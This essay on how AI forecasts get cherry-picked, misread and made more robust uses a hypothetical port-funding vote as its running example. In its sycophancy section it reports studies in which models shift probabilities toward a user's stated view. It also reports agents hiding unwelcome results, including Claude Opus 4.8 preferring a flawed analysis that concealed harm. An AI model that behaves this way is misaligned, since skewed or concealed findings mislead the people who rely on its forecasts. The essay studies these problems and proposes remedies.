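A forecaster could write, "The port has a 35% chance of opening by the end of 2030. The funding vote has a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, the port's chance rises to 60%, and if it fails, the chance falls to 10%." If someone quotes only the 60%, a listener who has the original can see that the quote leaves out the case where the vote fails, which is half of the probability. A listener who remembers only the 35% can still tell that something is missing, because the overall chance always lies between the highest and lowest branches, so if one branch is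 at 60%, another must be below 35%. A developer can use the same arithmetic to check an AI's forecasts for consistency.

Publishing the weights also commits the forecaster to a specific update. If the vote passes and nothing else has changed, the forecast should rise to 60%. If the forecaster announces 75% instead, it should explain the extra 15 points to readers, and supporters can't present the whole rise as a result of the vote.

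A writer could instead give the 30% chance that funding passes and the port opens on time, and the 5% chance that funding fails and the port still opens on time. If people quote these figures without mentioning funding, they are 25 points apart, compared with 50 points for the conditional forecasts of 60% and 10%. But readers can easily mistake 30% for the chance of opening on time once funding has passed, so these figures work better in a table than in a sentence.

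### Learning that funding passed, or making it pass

The forecast "60% if funding passes, 10% if it fails" gives the port's chances once we know the result of the vote. The 50-point difference is not necessarily the effect of the funding, because the result may also be evidence about the project. A council member may misread the difference as how much voting for the money would improve the port's chances.

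Suppose the ground at the site is equally likely to be firm or soft, and council members have seen a survey that the forecaster hasn't.

| Ground | Chance that the vote passes | Opens on time with funding | Opens on time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Soft | 20% | 20% | 5% |

If the forecaster learns that the vote has passed, the chance of firm ground rises from 50% to 80%. The port's chance is then

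0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

If someone makes the vote pass whatever the survey found, the ground is still as likely to be soft as firm, and the chance is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

Similarly, the chance of opening is 10% on learning that the vote has failed, but 17.5% if someone makes it fail. Funding therefore adds 27.5 percentage points, a little over half of the apparent 50. If the vote followed the survey more closely, passing 90% of the time on firm ground and 10% on soft, the same forecasts of 60% and 10% could arise even if the money made no difference, for instance because a private investor would replace it. The chances of opening would then be about 66% on firm ground and 4% on soft, with or without the council's money.

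The post on Astral Codex Ten gives a political example. An AI asked who would win the presidency if the Democrats nominated Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (AOC) might reason that the party would choose AOC, a socialist, only in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans. It could then give AOC a 90% chance and Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would do better in any given economy. A supporter of AOC could quote both figures correctly and still give the party bad advice. After seeing a draft of the post, the company FutureSearch added an option to ask its forecaster explicitly for the effect of a choice.

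The November forecast about AI has the same ambiguity. Governments are more likely to slow AI down if its progress alarms them, so learning that nobody did would be some evidence that progress had been less dramatic. A forecast for a world in which we learn this should be lower than one for a world in which something rules out a slowdown from the start. Lifland and colleagues presumably mean the second, since they want to show what will happen unless people act.

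Decision makers usually need forecasts of effects. Sarma and colleagues note that officials who know an event has a 20% chance still know little about whether a particular action would change it, and recommend asking how forecasts differ under different policies. Forecasts of effects are harder to score. After the vote, we can give a Brier score to the forecast for the result that occurred, but we never see what would have happened at the port under the other result. Developers could test such forecasts on trials that assign treatment at random and whose results the AI hasn't seen.

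Wording can at least distinguish the two kinds. "Winning the vote would raise the port's chance to 60%" sounds like a claim about the funding's effect. A forecaster can avoid implying this by writing, "If we learn that the vote has passed, our forecast will be 60%." A forecaster with a separate estimate of the effect could add, "We estimate that the funding itself adds about 28 points."

### Which branches to publish

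Every branch gives campaigners another number, so it should tell readers enough to be worth that risk. We can measure how much it tells them. If the overall probability is P, and branch i has probability pᵢ and weight wᵢ, learning which branch has come true improves the expected Brier score by

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − P)².

For the funding vote, the expected improvement is 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.0625, which is large relative to the expected score of 0.2275. Suppose the mayor has an even chance of re-election, and the port's chance is 37% if the mayor wins and 33% if not. Splitting the forecast by the election result improves the score by only 0.0004, while it adds two figures and may lead readers to argue about the mayor.

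Rare and extreme branches offer the least gain for the risk of cherry-picking they create. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a foreign investor doubles the budget, and that the port would then have a 90% chance of opening on time. Including this branch gains about 0.006, a tenth of the gain from the vote, but lets a supporter quote the forecast as a 90% chance of opening on time. A forecaster might still mention the investor if the council could help attract one, but should put the 2% in the same clause as the 90%.

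Each added yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of branches, so three conditions make eight, each with a forecast and a weight. The highest and lowest forecasts will usually be further apart than any single condition would put them. A reader who has already decided what to believe only has to find one forecast that supports it.

Forecasters should probably publish one condition, or two at most, and choose those that could change the forecast a lot and that readers will learn about or decide before they have to act. The funding vote meets these criteria. Once the council has voted, the forecaster should replace the branches with a new, dated overall figure so that nobody can keep quoting the branch that didn't happen.

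## Asking an AI again until the answer suits

When a central bank publishes a forecast, everyone argues about the same text, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks. A user can collect several forecasts by repeating the question, rewording it, hinting at the answer they want or trying another system, and then show the public only one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes the same freedom in research, where a scientist can keep changing the model, the prompt and the settings until the results support a conclusion.

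### What five tries can buy

Suppose a system's answers about the port vary around 35% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and roughly follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest of five independent answers lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

35 + 1.16 × 8 = 44.3.

A supporter who asks five times can therefore expect to quote about 44%, and an opponent who does the same, about 26%, a gap of almost 19 points from the same system and question.

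| Tries | Expected highest answer | Chance that at least one answer exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 14% |
| 10 | 47% | 27% |
| 20 | 50% | 46% |

Each extra try helps less than the one before, but a campaigner who only wants a forecast above 50% has almost a 50% chance of getting one within 20 tries. At the $8 Scott Alexander paid for his forecast about colds, 20 tries would cost $160.

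People can also do this without meaning to. Suppose a supporter accepts any answer above 35%, but assumes any lower answer is a mistake and asks once more. If they always accept the second answer, their final figure will average about 38%. The supporter double-checks only the unwelcome answers, and may not notice the bias because double-checking a surprising result sounds like good practice.

### How much answers really vary

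Eight points is realistic for some systems and too high for others. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran AI forecasters five times each on about 200 prediction-market questions. A plain search agent's forecasts varied by 9 to 11 points, even though it saw the market price each time. When the agent also kept structured notes on its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, the variation fell to about 3 points with two Gemini models but rose slightly with GPT-5.4. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) measured a variation of about 4 points on 50 questions for a system that must calculate a starting probability and then adjust it in explicit steps.

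| System | Standard deviation between runs | Expected gain from quoting the highest of five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain search | 10.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain search | 9.4 points | 10.9 points |
| GPT-5.4, explicit steps | 4.1 points | 4.8 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, explicit steps | 3.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, structured notes | 3.2 points | 3.7 points |
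| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured notes | 3.0 points | 3.5 points |

These are averages, and single questions can be much worse. On one question, five of Murphy's runs had a standard deviation of 20 points. They all started at 50%, then moved apart as different searches turned up different evidence.

We can also estimate how much forecasts vary between runs by measuring how much averaging improves the Brier score. If runs have a standard deviation of σ, averaging n of them lowers the expected score by σ²(1 − 1/n). In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, which lowered the score by 0.00996. This implies a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points.

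*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) seems to point the other way. It repeated each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variance was between the survey responses being forecast. The remaining 4%, between repetitions, corresponds to a standard deviation one-fifth as large as the total, because √0.04 = 0.2. At that ratio, if a system's probabilities for different events had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, its repeated answers about the same event would still have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

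Rewording the question can add to the variation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asked models for probabilities and sometimes told them that their answers would be scored by squared error. Adding that statement shifted a Llama model's answers by about 22 points, more than twice its usual variation. The GPT and DeepSeek models' answers differed by about as much as they usually vary, so the new wording may have done little. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning moved a model's ratings by 8 to 28 points compared with other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by only 3. Neither paper asked about future events, so these results show that rewording can change a model's answers, but not how much it usually changes a forecast.

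### Trying another system

The two systems that Alexander tried gave 7% and 8.8% for colds, and 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty on AI. The treaty forecasts are closer in percentage points (1.2 apart, compared with 1.8 for colds), but one is more than twice the other. Log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), reflect this because the difference between two log odds depends on the ratio of the odds. The forecasts differ by 0.25 in log odds for colds and by 0.80 for the treaty. An increase of 0.80 would raise the port's 35% to 55%.

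Preseen's system gave a higher figure than FutureSearch's both times. Two questions are far too few to establish a pattern, and part of each difference may be variation between runs. But someone who asks many questions could learn which system tends to give more encouraging answers.

Cao and colleagues give an example with a much larger gap. They asked three systems whether Apple's share price, then about 1% below $300, would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. OpenAI's o3-deep-research gave 45%, an open-source research agent gave 43%, and their own system gave 19%. The price closed below $300. They presumably chose this example because it makes their system look good, so it doesn't show how much systems usually differ.

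### Letting the model know what you want

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that, at worst, a chatbot will work out a user's opinion from the chat history and "parrot it back", so the user may not have to state it.

A shift toward the user's view isn't always sycophantic, because an opinion can be evidence. If a harbor engineer expects the port to open on time, a forecaster has some reason to raise its estimate. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared three versions of each question: one with no opinion, one saying that a named third party expected a certain outcome, and one saying that the user expected it. If the answer shifted more when the opinion was the user's than when it was the third party's, the extra shift counted as sycophancy. The questions were about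 how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it.

Atwell and colleagues reported the shifts in log odds. The table applies some of their averages to a forecast of 35%.

| Model | If a third party expects Yes | If the user expects Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 44.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.1% | 63.2% |

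GPT-4o-mini's answers shifted a lot when anyone stated an opinion, and only slightly more when that person was the user. The smallest Llama model's answers shifted toward the user's opinion but not toward a third party's. The comparison is imperfect because a real user often knows more about their own project than a stranger does, and a model could reasonably give that some weight.

BASIL also checked whether each answer followed by Bayes' rule from the model's own other estimates. When the model knew the user's opinion, its error grew if it had already moved too far toward that opinion, and mostly shrank if it had not moved far enough. Simple arithmetic would predict roughly this pattern, and a model that gets closer to the right answer by agreeing with its user has not reasoned any better.

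Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a remark for or against a position to the same question and compared how often six models took that position. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. For example, a model that answers yes 60% of the time after a remark favoring yes, and 30% after a remark favoring no, scores log₁₀ 2, or 0.3. On contested yes-or-no questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.65, which means they answered yes more than four times as often when the remark favored yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.06, so its answers moved slightly away from the user's view. Models generally agreed with the user more when the user sounded more certain.

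The way a user suggests an answer can affect a model's accuracy more than whether the user claims to be an expert. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions and tried 21 ways of suggesting an answer. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the user presented a wrong answer as something "we think" and asked what "we" thought the answer was. Crediting the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered it by 16 points, the next largest drop. Whether users called themselves experts changed accuracy by at most 2 points. These questions had known answers, and models may adopt a user's suggestion more readily when forecasting, because nobody can yet prove the answer wrong.

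A user can combine sycophancy with repetition. Suppose a supporter's stated opinion raises the average answer to 38.5%, as the Claude Haiku 4.5 figures suggest, and an opponent's lowers it by the same amount in log odds, to 31.6%. If each asks five times and quotes the answer that suits them best, and the standard deviation is 8 points, they can expect to quote about 48% and 22%. That gap is almost 26 points, compared with 19 if they ask five times without stating an opinion.

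### When the model has a view of its own

A user can also get a different answer by renaming the subject of the question. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical data under different labels across 1,800 runs. In the forecasting task, 843 made-up records implied a 58% probability that an attacker would win decisively in 2028. The agents gave higher probabilities when the data was labeled Turkey and Cyprus than when it was labeled China and Taiwan, which matched what most of them had believed beforehand.

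The effect was larger in a medical task, in which the data showed that something caused cancer. GLM-5.2 reached that conclusion in every run when the cause was labeled alcohol, but in only 12% of runs when it was labeled COVID-19 vaccination. Clearer instructions about the analysis narrowed this gap from 88 percentage points to 54. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no conclusions hardly changed with the labels in the medical and forecasting tasks, but they did change in a task about election fraud.

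It can be reasonable for an agent to use background knowledge, since we know more about alcohol and cancer than one dataset can show. But some agents also seemed to work harder to avoid unwelcome results. Claude Opus 4.8 ran about four times as many commands after finding that the "vaccine" caused cancer as after finding the same about alcohol. In 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs, it then preferred a flawed analysis that hid the harm. If a model is biased against government megaprojects, an opponent of the port could exploit this by describing the port as one.

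### Averaging over runs and wordings

The simplest remedy is for the system to run several times and report the average. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the standard deviation from 8 points to 8/√10, or about 2.5. Someone who repeats the whole procedure five times and quotes the highest average can then expect only about 38%. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, but take no longer if run in parallel.

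Averaging also improves accuracy. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and the median worked equally well. Most of the benefit came from the first few runs. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten forecasts did little better than a single run, so developers shouldn't leave the choice to another model.

The runs should also use different wordings. A developer could ask in half of them whether the port will open by the deadline and in the other half whether it will miss the deadline, then subtract the second group's answers from 100%. The developer has to check that every wording keeps the same resolution criteria.

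Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. If the conversation includes "I'm sure the port will open on time", every run will include it too. A system can avoid this by sending the forecaster only the neutral question. It could also ask once as if the user were a supporter and once as if they were an opponent, then average the two forecasts. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 example, the average of 38.5% and 31.6% is 35%. This doubles the number of runs, and it works only if the two versions shift the forecast by about the same amount in opposite directions.

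Telling the model not to be sycophantic is easier but unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić found that the instruction helped some models and made others worse. They had more success giving the model ten worked examples of how to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. With these examples, Claude Opus 4.6's score for confident users fell from 1.40 to 0.02, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned away from users' views, leaned away even more.

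### Making related forecasts agree

A user can sometimes get a convenient answer by asking about a related event. Suppose a system gives the port a 35% chance of opening on time and, in a separate conversation, a 43% chance of not doing so. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 78%. A supporter can subtract the second answer from 100% and quote a 57% chance of opening on time.

Gaps like this are common. Yuan and colleagues added a GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite, and measured how far the total was from 100%. The mean squared error was 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points.

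It's easy to make contradictory forecasts consistent, but hard to know which one to change. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second can't be more likely than the first. Setting both to 45% would remove the contradiction, but if the true chances were 40% and 30%, it would also make the correct 40% forecast wrong.

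Their method uses the reasoning behind each forecast to decide. It has three steps:

1. A model writes related questions for each original question. They include its opposite, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly broad events. With the original, this makes about seven questions on average.
2. The forecaster answers each question separately and explains its reasoning.
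3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the answers and explanations and gives revised probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and penalized large departures from the original forecasts.

On 1,587 test questions from ForecastBench, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The gap between an event and its opposite fell from about 22 points to 7. The table compares the method with some alternatives.

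| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the numbers agree | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| The method without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| The method without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |

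The last row suggests that the reward for consistency did not make the forecasts more accurate. Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to have come from the explanations. The method was more accurate than a simple average of ten runs, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). It was clearly more consistent, which leaves users fewer contradictory answers to cherry-pick from.

The method needs about seven forecasts for each answer, plus the model that reconciles them. It covers only three kinds of relationship, which don't include the law of total probability, the rule that ties the port's overall chance to the funding vote. Forecasts can also be consistent but wrong. A system that gives the port a 60% chance of opening on time and a 40% chance of missing the deadline passes the test, and so does one that gives 35% and 65%. A user can also still switch to another system, even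 if the first one is consistent.

### A public record of what people asked

A public record lets listeners see the answers that a user left out. An entry for the port might read:

> As of 5 December 2026, the AI's forecast is a 35% chance that a commercial ship will unload at the new terminal by 31 December 2030. This is the average of ten runs, which ranged from 23% to 46%. The user supplied no information or opinion.

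The entry should also name the exact model version and link to the full prompt and any earlier answers to the same question. If readers can see that 44% was the highest of five answers, and know that the answers have a standard deviation of 8 points, they can discount it by about nine points.

The record works only if the service creates it automatically. If users decide what to publish, they can try ten versions in private and register the one they like best. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that the result can look reproducible, because anyone who reruns the chosen prompt on the same model may get a similar answer. It concludes that ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before the analysis, can't prevent this kind of selection. Its title suggests committing to a prompt before the model that will run it is available.

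A city council could do something similar before a hearing. Both sides would agree on the wording, the system and the number of runs before anyone saw an answer, and the council would publish the result whatever it was. Ten runs at $8 each would cost $80, probably less than the cost of the time spent settling the wording. Either side could still ask another system privately, but that figure would look weak next to one from a method both sides had agreed to in advance.

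Automatic records also have drawbacks. A company may not want competitors to know that it is asking about a new product, so some forecasts have to stay private, and nobody should treat those as public evidence. The service also has to detect when two differently worded questions are the same. Once a model is retired, nobody can rerun its forecasts to check them.

### When the answer should change

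None of these remedies should stop a forecast from changing when a user supplies new evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested how models respond to new facts about everyday situations, such as learning that there is a water festival nearby after seeing wet ground and open umbrellas, which makes rain less likely. In all 15 model setups, one new fact moved the probability in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. When the fact was introduced with "Someone said that", the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15. Some discount for hearsay makes sense, but the data showed only which way the probability should move, so we can't tell from them whether the models moved it too much or too little.

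Suppose a council member tells the port forecaster that most colleagues have promised to vote for the funding. If the forecaster raises the vote's chance from 50% to 80%, the port's chance becomes

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

The rise from 35% to 50% is larger than most of the sycophantic shifts in the BASIL table, but it is legitimate if the claim is true. If the council member had only said "I'm sure it will open on time", the forecast should have moved much less. A developer can test for sycophancy by reversing the user's opinion while keeping the facts the same. If the forecast changes substantially, the model is probably responding to the opinion.

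That test won't catch a user who supplies only the favorable facts. A supporter can mention the promised votes and leave out the contractor's money troubles, and the model will raise its forecast because the promised votes are relevant evidence. The model should search for what the user left out and list the facts it couldn't confirm. The record could then read "50% if the user is right about the promised votes, 35% without that information", so that anyone who doubts the claim about the votes knows which figure to use.

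## How to test whether a presentation resists selective reading

To test whether a forecast format resists selective reading, researchers have to randomly assign people opposite stakes in the same forecast, then ask them how they interpret it. Using language models to play supporters and opponents costs much less and can help find a text's weak points, but the models don't yet imitate people's motivated reasoning well enough to replace human participants.

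### Measures of misreading and of usefulness

Call the forecaster's probability p and the probability a reader takes from the text r, both in percentage points. A bar over r means an average across readers. The motive gap is

M = r̄(for) − r̄(against),

where the first group gains if the event happens and the second gains if it doesn't. If supporters read the port forecast as 44% on average and opponents read it as 30%, M is 14 points. A gap of zero doesn't prove that people understood the forecast, since both sides may have read 35% as 60%.

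The excerpt error is the most that an accurate quotation can mislead:

X = max |r̄(e) − p|,

where e is any run of up to 15 words from the text and r̄(e) is the average reading among people who see only those words. If people who see "our forecast will rise to 60%" take the forecast to be 60%, the excerpt error is at least 25 points. A 60-word text contains 795 such runs, most of them harmless or meaningless, so a developer needs a quick way to pick out the worst 20 or so. The final figure should then come from new readers. If 50 people judge each of 20 equally misleading excerpts, with a standard deviation of 20 points, luck alone will make one of them look about 5 points worse than it is.

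Two more measures cover memory and retelling:

D = mean |r(t) − p| and R = mean |r(s) − p|.

Here r(t) is what a reader remembers t days later, and r(s) is what a new reader takes from a summary or retelling s. Both measures average the size of each person's error, so the errors of someone who remembers 15% and someone who remembers 55% don't cancel out.

A text can do well on all four measures by giving readers almost no information. Suppose everyone who reads "The port's future is uncertain" answers 50%, whether immediately, two weeks later or after a retelling. The motive gap is zero and the other errors are each 15 points, so this text has a lower excerpt error than a full forecast that scores 25 points.

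To catch this, researchers can use the same format for several forecasts, such as 15%, 35%, 60% and 90%, and calculate

U = 1 − mean (r − p)² / mean (p̄ − p)²,

where p̄ is the average forecast, here 50%. U is 1 if everyone reads every forecast correctly, and 0 if people would have done as well by always answering 50%. If the forecasts are right, (r − p)², with the probabilities written as fractions, is also exactly what a misreading adds to the reader's expected Brier score. Readings that are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 points give U = 1 − 400/787.5 = 0.49.

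A presentation that gave only "35%" would score close to 1 even though it left out the funding vote. Researchers should therefore also tell readers that the vote has passed and ask what the forecast is now. The share who answer about 60% shows how many took in the conditional forecast. The test should also include a decision, such as whether to lease a shop near the terminal, because Oral and colleagues found that people's judgments aren't a reliable substitute for their decisions.

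### An experiment with assigned stakes

An experiment in *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) shows how to make people want an outcome without giving them a reason to expect it. In the experiment, 145 Oxford students saw charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. Each student was randomly assigned to be a "farmer", who earned more if the price was high, or a "baker", who earned more if it was low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than bakers' (standard error £123), or 3.8% of the possible range.

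The students predicted prices themselves, so nobody had a forecast to misread. A test of forecast formats could keep the random roles and add a question about the text:

1. Researchers choose a real port project whose deadline has passed and remove its name and dates. An AI system that doesn't know the outcome forecasts it from information available before the funding vote, and gives 35%. Participants can't look up what happened, and the researchers can pay them immediately.
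2. A computer randomly makes each participant a supporter, who can earn $5 if the port opened on time, or an opponent, who can earn $5 if it didn't.
3. Each participant reads one of two versions, also chosen at random. The worded version is "There is a real possibility that the terminal will open by its deadline. The chances are good if the funding vote passes and poor if it fails." The numbered version is "There is a 35% chance that the terminal will open by its deadline. If we learn that the vote has passed, our forecast will rise to 60%, and if it has failed, it will fall to 10%."
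4. The text disappears. Participants learn that they can earn $5 by answering, to within 3 points, "What overall chance did the forecaster give?"
5. They then answer "What do you yourself think the chance is?" for a bonus based on the Brier score.
6. They repeat this in the same role for three other projects, with forecasts of 15%, 60% and 90%. Two weeks later, the researchers ask again what each forecast said.

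A random draw decides whether the researchers pay a participant for the stake or for one of the answers, never both. If they paid for both, a cautious supporter could hedge by stating a low probability, which would earn a good bonus if the port was late. Opponents could do the reverse, and the gap in stated beliefs would shrink. In the wheat experiment, 13 students admitted to hedging their predictions, and including them lowered the difference from £452 to £390.

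Participants learn of the accuracy payment only after reading the text, so it can't change how they read it, but it gives them a reason to report their reading honestly. This timing helps separate people who misinterpret unwelcome data from people who interpret it correctly but give the answer that suits their side, a distinction drawn in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022).

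Paying people for accuracy may not help much, however. Chung and colleagues offered some of their 3,050 American participants $1 for correctly interpreting a table about mask mandates, and on average this made no difference to accuracy. Mayraz raised the largest accuracy bonus from £1 to £5, and the gap between farmers and bakers did not shrink.

### Why the two questions must stay apart

If researchers only ask how likely the port is to open on time, a supporter who answers 60% may have misread the forecast, or may have read it correctly and disbelieved it. A better text can fix the misreading but may not change the disbelief, which could be reasonable if the supporter knows something about ports. In Strueder and colleagues' trial, nearly all the women reported the survival rate correctly, yet many expected their own baby to do much better. In Paris, Bosetti and colleagues asked for probabilities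 "based on the projections we have just shown you", which participants could have understood as asking either what the projections showed or what they themselves believed.

The order of the questions could also matter. Someone who has just reported 35% may feel they ought to believe it. Chung and colleagues found that people interpreted the mask table more accurately when it suited their politics, but only if a set of arithmetic questions came after the table rather than before it. An extra group should therefore answer the belief question first, so researchers can see whether the order changes the result.

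### Retelling by people with something to gain

To test for the retelling error, some participants have to pass the forecast on to others. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) provides a good model. In that study, 500 "senders" saw how many of the balls in a box were red. Each sender then described the chance of drawing a red ball to a "receiver", who earned more for estimating it accurately. Depending on the round, senders did better if the receiver's estimate was accurate, high or low.

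Receivers' estimates were 22.7 percentage points higher when senders wanted a high estimate than when they wanted a low one. Senders who could choose between a number and a word chose the word 14% of the time when they wanted the receiver to be accurate, and about 25 percentage points more often when they wanted to push the estimate up or down. When senders wanted a high estimate, 49% of their verbal messages overstated the chance by more than 3 percentage points, compared with 26% of their numerical ones. Receivers who were told what the sender stood to gain still corrected for it too little.

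For the port, supporters and opponents could each write one sentence about the forecast to a new participant, who would earn money for stating the original probability. The motive gap after retelling is the difference between the answers of the supporters' readers and those of the opponents' readers. It could easily be larger than the gap among first readers, since open persuasion seems to distort estimates far more than private hope does. On a scale of 100, 22.7 points is about six times the gap between farmers and bakers, although the tasks were very different.

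### How many people the experiment needs

The main question is whether the motive gap differs between the formats, so the result depends on four averages:

Δ = [r̄(worded, for) − r̄(worded, against)] − [r̄(numbered, for) − r̄(numbered, against)].

With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/n, and Δ has a standard error of 2σ/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of 5 points,

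n = 4σ² × 2.80² / Δ² = 4 × 20² × 7.85 / 5² = 502.

The experiment therefore needs about 500 people in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in all. Comparing how people read the two formats on average, without any stakes, would need only about 500 people in total.

| Standard deviation | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 per group | 130 per group | 30 per group |
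| 20 points | 1,400 per group | 500 per group | 130 per group |
| 30 points | 3,140 per group | 1,130 per group | 280 per group |

A standard deviation of 20 percentage points is reasonable for likelihood words. If the middle half of readings for "likely" runs from 55% to 85%, and readings roughly follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 22 points. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies covering 145 terms and also found that readings varied a lot within and between studies. Readings of a number will vary less, but most will cluster at the correct answer, so the formula is only approximate. Chung and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating their experiment 1,000 times to choose their sample size.

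The difference between the two versions may be smaller than five points. If the worded version produced a gap of 3.8 points, as in the wheat experiment, and the numbered version removed it completely, the difference would be only 3.8 points. An experiment with 500 people per group would have about a 56% chance of detecting it, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 885 people per group.

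Asking each participant about all four forecasts costs less than recruiting more people. If one person's answers to different forecasts have a correlation of 0.3, the average of four answers has (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.475 times the variance of a single answer. The required sample then falls from 885 to about 420.

### An invented set of results

Suppose the researchers recruit 500 people per group. The figures below are invented. All are in percentage points except U, which covers all four forecasts.

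| Invented result | Worded version | Numbered version |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' average reading | 52 | 36 |
| Opponents' average reading | 43 | 35 |
| **Motive gap** | **9** | **1** |
| Supporters' average belief | 55 | 47 |
| Opponents' average belief | 43 | 37 |
| **Gap in beliefs** | **12** | **10** |
| Excerpt error | 37 | 25 |
| Error right after reading | 19 | 3 |
| Error after two weeks | 21 | 10 |
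| Error after a retelling | 23 | 12 |
| Usefulness (U) | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The motive gap is 8 points smaller with the numbered version than with the worded one. If readings have standard deviations of 20 points for the worded version and 8 for the numbered one, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 11 points, so the numbered version clearly reduces misreading. The gap in beliefs is only 2 points smaller, with an interval from 1.5 points larger to 5.5 points smaller, so the numbers may not have changed what people believe. A developer who announced that numbers "cut the motive gap by 89%" would be right, but many listeners would assume that supporters and opponents now agreed about the port.

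The rows on memory could also mislead someone. Over two weeks, the error grew by 7 points for the numbered version and only 2 for the worded one, but people who read the worded version started out much less accurate. After two weeks, their error was still about twice that of people who read the numbers.

The most misleading excerpt from the version that used words was "The chances are good", which people took to mean a 72% chance. The most misleading excerpt from the version that used numbers was "our forecast will rise to 60%", which leaves out the condition. The developer could next try "a passed vote would mean a 60% forecast" and test whether the shorter condition is kept in more excerpts.

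Researchers should name their main measure before they collect data. If they test five independent measures at the 5% level and the formats don't really differ, the chance that at least one difference looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. They could also set a minimum U in advance, so that a vague text can't rank first.

### Whether language models can stand in for readers

A simulated reader is a language model that stands in for a human reader and reports the forecast it takes from a text. A developer might tell one copy that it supports a proposed port and another that it opposes the port, then test hundreds of drafts in an afternoon. This works only if the models respond to a motive roughly as people do, and recent studies give little reason to assume they do.

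*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved toward their party's position on an energy law. The models' results did not closely match people's in any of the four experiments. The highest rank correlation was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match, and many were near zero. Seven of the models also declined to answer too often in at least one experiment, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate a dispute.

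Most of these tests didn't give the models a persona (a description of the person to imitate). One of the four experiments added demographic details, but the models' answers still didn't follow a human pattern. Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which giving models a political affiliation, or an occupation and a goal, did change their answers. But a persona that changes a model's answers may not change them by the right amount.

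Personas can easily exaggerate partisan feeling. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) compared simulated American partisans with survey data on how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Full personas made this gap too large. Removing one statement about the person's feelings toward the parties brought the gap to the surveyed value, and removing more information pushed it below that. A developer could therefore get a large, realistic or small motive gap from the same model by editing the persona, and would need human data to know which was realistic.

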